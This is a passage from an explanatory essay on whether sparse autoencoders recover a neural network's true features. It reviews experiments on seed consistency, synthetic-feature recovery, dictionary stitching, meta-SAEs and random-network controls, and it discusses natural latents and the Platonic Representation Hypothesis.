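A perfect search would find the second row, which is sparser than the truth. Cui and colleagues' encoder, which measures how far the activation points along each direction and sets negative results to zero, finds only one of the three features. Cui and colleagues prove that this encoder is optimal for reconstruction in arrangements like this one, and that it recovers the true features when they are so sparse that an activation almost never contains more than one.

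Different encoder weights wouldn't fix the problem. Exactly rebuilding every activation in the plane with at most two latents requires the "up" latent to be active whenever the activation is within 120 degrees of straight up, a range of 240 degrees. But a one-step ReLU latent is active only on one side of a straight line.

One reply is that a more powerful encoder might find features that the network itself can't use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the argument that a code found by repeated search may be beyond the reach of a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, which is what a network's next layer of neurons applies. This is a good reason to use a one-step encoder to find what the next layer of neurons can respond to. But networks have many layers. If $x_1$ is the horizontal part of the activation and $x_2$ the vertical part, the correct strength for "up"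 in the sparsest code is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_2 + |x_1|/\sqrt{3}\big)$$

Two neurons can compute $|x_1|$, as in the XOR network, and a neuron in the next layer can complete the feature. The network can therefore compute the feature in two layers, although a one-step encoder cannot.

### Counting bits instead of latents

Description length, the measure behind Dennett's real patterns, counts the bits needed to send someone the dictionary and the activations. For each activation, we have to name the active latents, give their strengths and correct any remaining error. Naming a latent takes more bits when the dictionary is larger.

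In the original colour-and-shape example, the strengths are always the same and there are no errors, so only the dictionary and the names take up bits. Each direction is a list of six numbers. If each number takes 8 bits, a direction takes 48, and the totals for equally common figures are:

| | Six separate latents | Nine compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the dictionary | 6 × 48 = 288 | 9 × 48 = 432 |
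| Bits to name a figure | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |

The compounds no longer have an advantage, because picking one name from a list of nine takes as many bits as picking one of three colours and one of three shapes. The separate latents give a total description 144 bits shorter because their dictionary is smaller. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, naming a figure would again take the same number of bits either way, but the dictionary would need 200 separate directions or 10,000 compound ones. Dennett objected to naming a noisy frame "F" for the same reason.

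Compounds can still win if colours and shapes are correlated. When blue figures are usually squares, we can save bits by giving "blue square" a short name. The average saving per figure is the mutual information $I$ between colour and shape, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. For $N$ figures, the nine compounds give the shorter description when

$$N \times I > 144$$

If $I$ is 0.1 bits, this happens after 1,440 figures. If every blue figure is a square, every red one a circle and every green one a triangle, three compounds replace six separate latents and are the better choice from the start.

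The two measures therefore lead to different dictionary sizes. Under the sparsity penalty, adding latents never makes the best possible dictionary worse, so there is no reason to stop until every distinct activation has its own latent. Description length limits the dictionary's size, because a new latent has to save more bits than it takes to describe its direction.

The limit still depends on the experimenter's choices. It rises with the amount of data, as it did in the giraffe example, and falls if we store the dictionary more precisely. It also depends on the code. For example, we could name the colour first and then name the shape from a list of short names specific to that colour. For large $N$, this would save nearly as many bits as the compounds without adding any directions.

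Judging latents by description length removes the automatic reward for combining features. But with a simple code and enough figures in which colour and shape are correlated, this test still favours a latent for blue squares, even if every later layer uses colour and shape separately.

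## What experiments show about the features sparse autoencoders find

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no different set would do as well), complete (it leaves out nothing the network needs) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). If later layers in the colour-and-shape example use colour and shape separately, the six separate latents are complete and atomic, while the nine compounds are complete but not atomic. Removing the latent for blue would make the set of six incomplete.

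Bricken and colleagues suggested that an SAE with enough latents might find a network's true features. Researchers have since tested SAEs against each of the three conditions. They have also asked whether latents reflect anything the network learned, since readable latents might come from the text alone or from the way SAEs work.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a network has a single set of features and SAEs recover it, changing the seed should make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

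Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to work out which latents in the two SAEs corresponded. They used an algorithm that matches the latents in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

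By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict well where the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but any single run still missed some interpretable latents.

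A similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for comparing alternative lists of features. In the football and cooking example, the directions for French and for French football have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If one run found the languages and subjects separately and another found their four combinations, all four latents could count as shared even though the two runs had found different features.

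Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local optima (dictionaries that no small adjustment can improve). If they are right, the experiment is weaker evidence against uniqueness than it seems, because the loss might have one best dictionary that no run reached. A better training procedure would then remove the disagreement. Even if many dictionaries were equally good by the loss, the network could have a single set of features that minimizing the loss wouldn't identify.

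Overlap between runs also depended on the settings. It increased with longer training, which supports the reply that some SAEs are undertrained. It decreased when more latents could be active at once, and when the SAEs had more latents, even though adding latents was supposed to bring SAEs closer to the true features. Runs of SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than runs of TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

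### Measuring and improving consistency

Other researchers think that much better agreement is possible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measure agreement by the average similarity of paired decoder directions:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\ \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

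Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_i$ are the directions from two runs, $n$ is the number of latents in each run, and $\pi$ pairs the latents of one run with those of the other. Two identical dictionaries score 1. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored about 0.80. Pairs of latents with similar directions also tended to have descriptions with similar meanings.

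This result conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's than it appears to, because an average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with anywhere from about a third to all of the latents passing the 0.7 threshold for a good match. All of them would pass if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but only about a third would if those pairs matched perfectly and the rest fell just short of 0.7.

The share of latents that match across SAEs also depends on which latents researchers count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which proposes a way to make training more stable, uses Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared latents but excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions hardly agree, many of which collapsed during training. If a fifth of the latents in each SAE are excluded this way and have no match, 50% agreement among the rest is 40% agreement overall.

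Two runs may also find the same structure but divide it differently. Suppose a network represents the days of the week on a circle in a plane. One run covers the plane with three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every activation in the plane. The closest directions from the two runs are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's method would count no latents as shared. Song and colleagues' measure ignores the sign of the similarity, so it would pair each latent with its exact opposite and give a perfect score of 1. Neither score shows that the runs found the same plane but used different directions to cover it.

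Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that something like this happens. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in a separately trained SAE. Across models, layers and SAE designs, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing an unstable latent made little difference, and most unstable latents responded to rare details of wording or spelling. In artificial data, however, features with several dimensions produced unstable latents even though every run found the right subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent).

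This lets defenders of SAEs make a more modest claim, that different training runs agree on a stable core of important latents and on some larger subspaces. The evidence for the core is good, but we should expect some agreement whatever the network's features are, because the loss most tightly constrains the latents that reduce reconstruction error the most. The contribution of these latents to the model's predictions is better evidence that the network uses the information they carry, though the network may divide that information differently.

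### Tests with known features

Researchers can test recovery directly by generating artificial activations from features they have chosen and checking whether an SAE finds those features. Song and colleagues did this with 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three directions active at a time. The directions that TopK SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Agreement between runs closely followed recovery, so in this case consistency was a good indicator of recovery. But the researchers had given the TopK SAEs the correct numbers of latents and active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

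Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder test with 3,200 random features in only 100 dimensions. Each sample had 20 active features on average. They tested four recent SAE designs, again with the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if the similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was more than 0.8.

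| | Features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | About 67% for three designs | About 71% |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by the other three designs | Almost none | 7–9% |

One of the three unsuccessful designs, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 equally common features. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of samples, whereas TopK fixes the number for each sample. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

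Any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, so codes with at most 50 active features meet the independence condition. Nearly every sample had far fewer than 50, so the true code was the only sparse one. Most of the methods missed it while still explaining two thirds of the variance, and neither an absence of features nor rival sparse codes can account for these failures.

When features differed in frequency, all four designs found mainly the common ones. The most common features could appear in about 6% of samples, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. If their strengths are similar, leaving out the rarest feature adds only about 1/20,000 as much to the average error as leaving out the most common one, so training to minimise average error barely favours learning the rarest.

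TopK's success with equally common features supports the view that better methods can recover features that others miss. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because in their later tests on real activations, TopK did no better than the other designs. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike most concepts in text. Since the researchers built the features into the data, these tests can show whether a method works but not whether a language model has features of this kind.

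### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with a method they call stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

For example, if the smaller SAE has a latent for blue but none for square, it reconstructs only the blue part of a blue square's activation, with a squared error of 1. Adding a square latent from the larger SAE removes the error, so that latent is novel. If the smaller SAE already has both latents, adding a blue-square latent from the larger SAE makes the reconstruction include both features twice, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. The blue-square latent carries no new information, but it can replace the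 other two. Leask and colleagues call such latents reconstruction latents.

They found many latents of both kinds. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice as much as the larger SAE's. Other latents in larger SAEs were similar to several latents in a smaller one, as a blue-square latent would be.

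Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the researchers mostly sorted latents by similarity. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Latents below this threshold tended to improve the reconstruction, but the rule can misclassify compounds of three or more parts. If we add a perpendicular direction for size, the direction for a large blue square has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each of its three parts, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three.

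The "make sure" example is still convincing because the smaller SAE reconstructed those inputs poorly. It shows that small SAEs are incomplete, which defenders can accept because Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts it. The defenders' remaining hope is that some larger dictionary contains every feature.

The experiment gives no sign of a size at which that happens. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14. Even zero error wouldn't show that a dictionary is complete, because one that memorised every activation would have no error and might contain none of the units that the network uses. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

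### Splitting the Einstein latent

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE treats each of the 49,152 decoder directions from a GPT-2 SAE as a data point and rebuilds it from a set of 2,304 meta-latents, using four on average. Some of the results were:

| Latent | Some of the meta-latents that rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
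| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compounds of latents from smaller ones, as we would expect from a sparsity penalty that favours compounds.

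These results show that many directions in the dictionary have readable parts. Whether a latent is atomic for the network is a further question, because a split can be readable in both directions. In the football example, French football is a combination of French and football. But the French direction is also the average of the directions for French football and French cooking:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

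A meta-SAE with latents for the two combinations could therefore split "French" into "French football" and "French cooking". Both splits are exact and easy to read, but they differ in which features are the smaller ones. To choose between them, we have to know how later layers use the activation.

The network might also represent Einstein as a single unit with a direction close to those of other scientists and other Germans. Similar concepts often have similar directions, so a meta-SAE could find shared components even if no later layer handled them separately. The components may also leave something out, since the meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a network that completes sentences about him and Einstein differently needs information beyond these shared labels.

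Interventions would give better evidence than readable labels, which can't show whether the network uses parts of the Einstein direction separately or treats Einstein as a single unit. Researchers could remove the "German" part of the direction and see which answers change. If the model's answers about his nationality changed but its answers about his work didn't, the network would appear to use that part separately. If all the answers changed together, Einstein would look more like a single unit.

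Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results are strong evidence that making an SAE larger is not enough to find them, since larger dictionaries gain new compounds along with new information. A method without a sparsity penalty on compounds might do better.

### Mixed and duplicated latents

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, approach atomicity through the use that people make of latents. They say that latents should serve as atomic interpretable units, the basic terms in which we explain what a network does. They set five requirements:

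- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The latents together cover all the concepts.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- Every latent is sometimes active.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

The last requirement exists because people can't follow an explanation with thousands of terms. The others require latents to match a set of concepts one to one, so we can check them only after choosing how detailed those concepts should be. "Atomic" has a different meaning here than it does for Leask and colleagues. In the football example, one list meets all five requirements if the concepts are language and subject, and the other does if the concepts are their combinations. We can therefore use the framework to identify bad dictionaries, but not to determine which of two good ones contains the network's own units.

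Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. They argue that the usual scores hide problems because they give every latent equal weight, although some latents are far more active than others. In dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activity on an input. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by their average share of the activity, which they call dominance.

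Zhang and Wang also changed the test for labels. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but its label mentions only Socrates. A random sample of text is unlikely to contain either, so the label can seem perfect just by predicting that the latent is never active. Zhang and Wang instead gave a language model three passages on which the latent had low, medium and high activity, and asked it to use the label to put them in order. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

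For the most dominant quarter of latents, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap remained when the researchers compared latents that were active equally often and when they used different language models to write and judge the labels. The gap reached about five or six percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but two other designs showed no significant gap. In artificial data with known concepts, dominant latents were also less likely to be active only within one concept.

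This is good evidence that heavily used latents are somewhat more mixed, but the average difference is small. Dominance measures a latent's share of activity in the SAE, so a dominant latent isn't necessarily the one that most affects what the network does next, although Zhang and Wang sometimes describe it that way.

Duplication was more marked. Zhang and Wang treated two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent. Some redundant pairs had nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, so they added almost the same thing to the reconstruction in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

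In one SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent responded to definite articles and another to possessive words such as "whose". One was active on 316 tokens and the other on 57, but they were active together on only seven. The researchers added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations at 18 places where neither latent was active. Both directions usually made "aim" more likely as the next word, and their effects varied across the 18 places in nearly the same way.

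If later layers respond to both latents in the same way, the network may have just one feature here, with the SAE adding the distinction between articles and possessives, although an interpreter who looked only at the activating text would list two. The test covered one pair of latents and one target word, so it is only an illustration, but it shows how an intervention can give a reason to merge latents that doesn't depend on the interpreter's taste.

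### Networks with random weights

A latent could pass every test of its label and still reflect nothing that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked for this by training SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

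- The normal trained model.
- Models with new random weights, drawn to have the same average and spread as the trained ones. Some kept the trained model's word vectors and others didn't.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

For each sparse autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted which words activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored little better than chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

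The control suggests why random networks do so well. A network with random weights still produces a similar activation each time the word "Paris" appears, and most words are absent from most sentences. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Paris" even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, since passing on the structure of its input is a simple kind of computation.

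The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models most latents still responded to only one or a few words in later layers.

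Defenders can therefore reasonably reply that SAEs do find the effects of training and that the usual scores don't measure them. But then a high label score can't support the claim that a latent belongs to the trained network's computation. To support that claim, researchers need to compare the results with those from a random network, or test what the latent does.

### Dictionaries with random parts

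Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder directions instead, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

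These were the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy when one latent identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

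The editing test replaces some of one city's latent activity with another's. A successful edit might change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer for the city's language as French. The soft-frozen SAE matched the fully trained one on this test and nearly matched it on labels, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen directions are too close to random to match real features, so the scores must be easy to reach without finding any. Their argument underestimates how much a direction can learn within that limit. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can have the form

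$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a true feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen dictionary could thus contain a great deal of learned information about the features, although none of its latents would point exactly at one.

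The fully frozen versions are better tests, but each one freezes either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trains the other. A label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, so readable latents are unsurprising when only the decoder is frozen. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7, so random directions can produce some readable latents, but far fewer than a trained SAE does.

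The fully trained SAEs also outperformed the frozen versions more often than the abstract's phrase "match fully-trained SAEs" suggests. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two models, identified concepts significantly better in 21, and edited facts significantly better in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that description. A new design that clearly beat the frozen versions would give better evidence of feature recovery than one that only scored well.

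### Latents that match by chance

Random latents can identify concepts partly because, among tens of thousands of them, some will correlate by chance with almost any property in a sample of text. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapted a statistical method to limit such false discoveries. It tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia 70M on about 4,000 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

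The method creates a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The knockoffs are correlated with one another in the same way as the real latents but provide no extra information about the labels. A classifier then uses all the real latents and all the knockoffs to predict whether each review is positive. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the latent's score is

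$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant latent is as likely to score worse than its knockoff as better, so the number of latents with large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that he could expect at most 10% of the selected latents to be false discoveries. The method selected 129 of the 512 latents, about a quarter.

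The other three quarters may still be real, despite the paper's title. A latent for French or football could be one of the network's basic units and still be irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. The method may also leave out a relevant latent if another provides the same information. Its guarantee depends on a model of how latent activity is distributed, and Enkhbayar used a bell curve, although most latents are inactive most of the time. The test is a useful precaution when someone claims that particular latents track sentiment, but it provides little evidence about whether SAEs recover a network's features.

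### Latents that miss examples

Most checks on labels begin with text that activates a latent, so they can overlook text that should activate it but doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, but no label, and asked it to write ten similar ones. They define a latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

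Most of the latents the researchers tested in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million latents, did well. But among 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages were at fault, the researchers asked human judges to compare them with the originals. The judges couldn't distinguish 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent from text that did activate it, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the latent.

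Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. These averages exclude latents that rarely activate or that need a long passage to activate, which made up 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

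Absorption could explain part of the decline, because larger dictionaries have more narrow latents that can activate in place of a broad one. In that case, the SAE may still represent the concept across several latents. Tian and colleagues suggest testing whether groups of latents respond more reliably than single ones.

Alternatively, the latent may respond reliably to a narrower property that neither the language model nor the human judges noticed. Its low sensitivity would then result from our misunderstanding of the latent. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could check which other latents activate on the missed passages, and whether the network treats those passages differently from the ones that activate the original latent.

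## Whether agreement between models shows that features are natural

Two SAEs trained on one network may agree only because they share a loss. If separately trained networks also come to have the same features, the explanation may lie in the world they all learned about. The argument has three premises:

1. Separately trained networks come to have similar features, and the similarity grows as the networks improve.
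2. The best explanation is that the world contains structure that any good predictor has to find.
3. A feature that any good predictor has to find is natural, whoever interprets the network.

If all three are true, the shared features are natural in a sense that doesn't depend on the interpreter. Some philosophers of science make a similar argument for convergent realism, the view that scientific theories are converging on the truth. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) relates its version of the argument to this view.

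The three main versions differ over what is supposed to agree:

- The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and others put forward in 2020, is about the insides of networks. It states that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in different models. The early evidence was that image models with different designs all had units for edges and curves.
- John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the world. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a few summary variables are enough to predict distant parts of it. Many kinds of mind should therefore come to use the same variables.
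- The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about similarities between inputs. Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and so increasingly agree about which inputs are alike.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea of a natural abstraction precise. They think people's concepts must largely agree, because babies learn words from a handful of examples and so must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. They then ask when such agreement is guaranteed. Their answer uses latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities in a model of the world and not units of an SAE. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

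- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so one part tells us nothing more about the others.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

Temperature is a standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, every large chunk has the same temperature. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant chunk.

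Suppose the four kinds of text about football and cooking are equally common, and we cut each text in half. Each half shows the text's language and subject, plus one detail of its own that is like the result of a coin toss.

| Variable | Bits | Are the halves independent given it? | Does each half determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | No, they still share a subject | Yes |
| Language and subject | 2 | Yes | Yes |
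| Everything in the first half | 3 | Yes | No, the second half doesn't show the first half's detail |

Only language and subject together meet both conditions.

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the halves but explain them with different variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of calculating her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If each half determines Alice's variable, her variable consists of information that the halves share. Bob's variable must contain all such information to make the halves independent, so Alice can calculate hers from it. Conversely, Bob's variable might be the whole first half or the whole second half, so Alice can be certain of calculating hers only if either half alone is enough, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem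 holds approximately when the conditions do.

This result supports the idea that some concepts are natural for every interpreter. Even a being that tracked each molecule of a gas could calculate the temperature from what it knew, though it might never do so. The theorem shows that an agent's model contains the information in a natural latent, but not that the agent uses the latent.

Natural latents don't always exist. If the two halves of a text had the same subject only 90% of the time, there would be no exact natural latent, because knowing the second half's subject would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first half's. At 99%, the uncertainty would be 0.08 bits, and language and subject would come close to meeting both conditions.

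The answer also depends on how we divide the system into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents divide it in the same way. If the two parts are a French text and its English translation, they share a subject but not a language, so the natural latent no longer includes the original text's language.

A natural latent, when one exists, is unique only up to relabelling. A single variable with the values "French football", "French cooking", "English football" and "English cooking" carries the same 2 bits as language and subject, and meets both conditions equally well. The theorem therefore determines which information two agents must share, but gives no reason to prefer either list of features.

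### How similar whole representations are

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. They consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under ideal conditions, its activations $\mathbf{h}$ for observations $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbf{h}(a)\cdot\mathbf{h}(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

The left side measures how similar the two activations are, and the right side measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. Suppose every event has exactly one image and one caption. The images of two events then occur together as often as their captions do, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on captions should learn the same similarities.

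Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. For example, Huh and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to photograph. They still expect real networks to converge to the extent that their inputs share information. Their reasons are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

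Huh and colleagues tested this on captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Each list had ten neighbours drawn from 1,024 images, so a score of 0.16 means the lists shared 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

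The upward trend could also have a less interesting cause. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and found the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score $s$:

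$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a $\tau$ of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a $\tau$ of 0.36. Both calibrated scores are about 0.22, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, linear CKA, compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs or the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

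*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the contrast between local and global agreement. For each model, the researchers connected all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length. Larger models generally agreed more about which inputs were directly linked, even after calibration, but this trend faded when the lengths of the links also had to match. The researchers take the agreement about links as evidence of global convergence on relations between inputs.

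Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a tree always joins each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. But they also found a weakness in the evidence against global convergence. Calibrating the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, and in one family of models it made scores that had risen with model size fall instead. When they compared fixed layers, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore unsettled whether models converge globally.

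Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more images. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of images as neighbours.

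Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together. Strictness alone can't explain why agreement between images and text almost disappeared, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement keeps growing as language models improve. Among the 55 language models they compared, the recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued it on two measures closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions brought text and image models closer only up to about 100 to 250 words.

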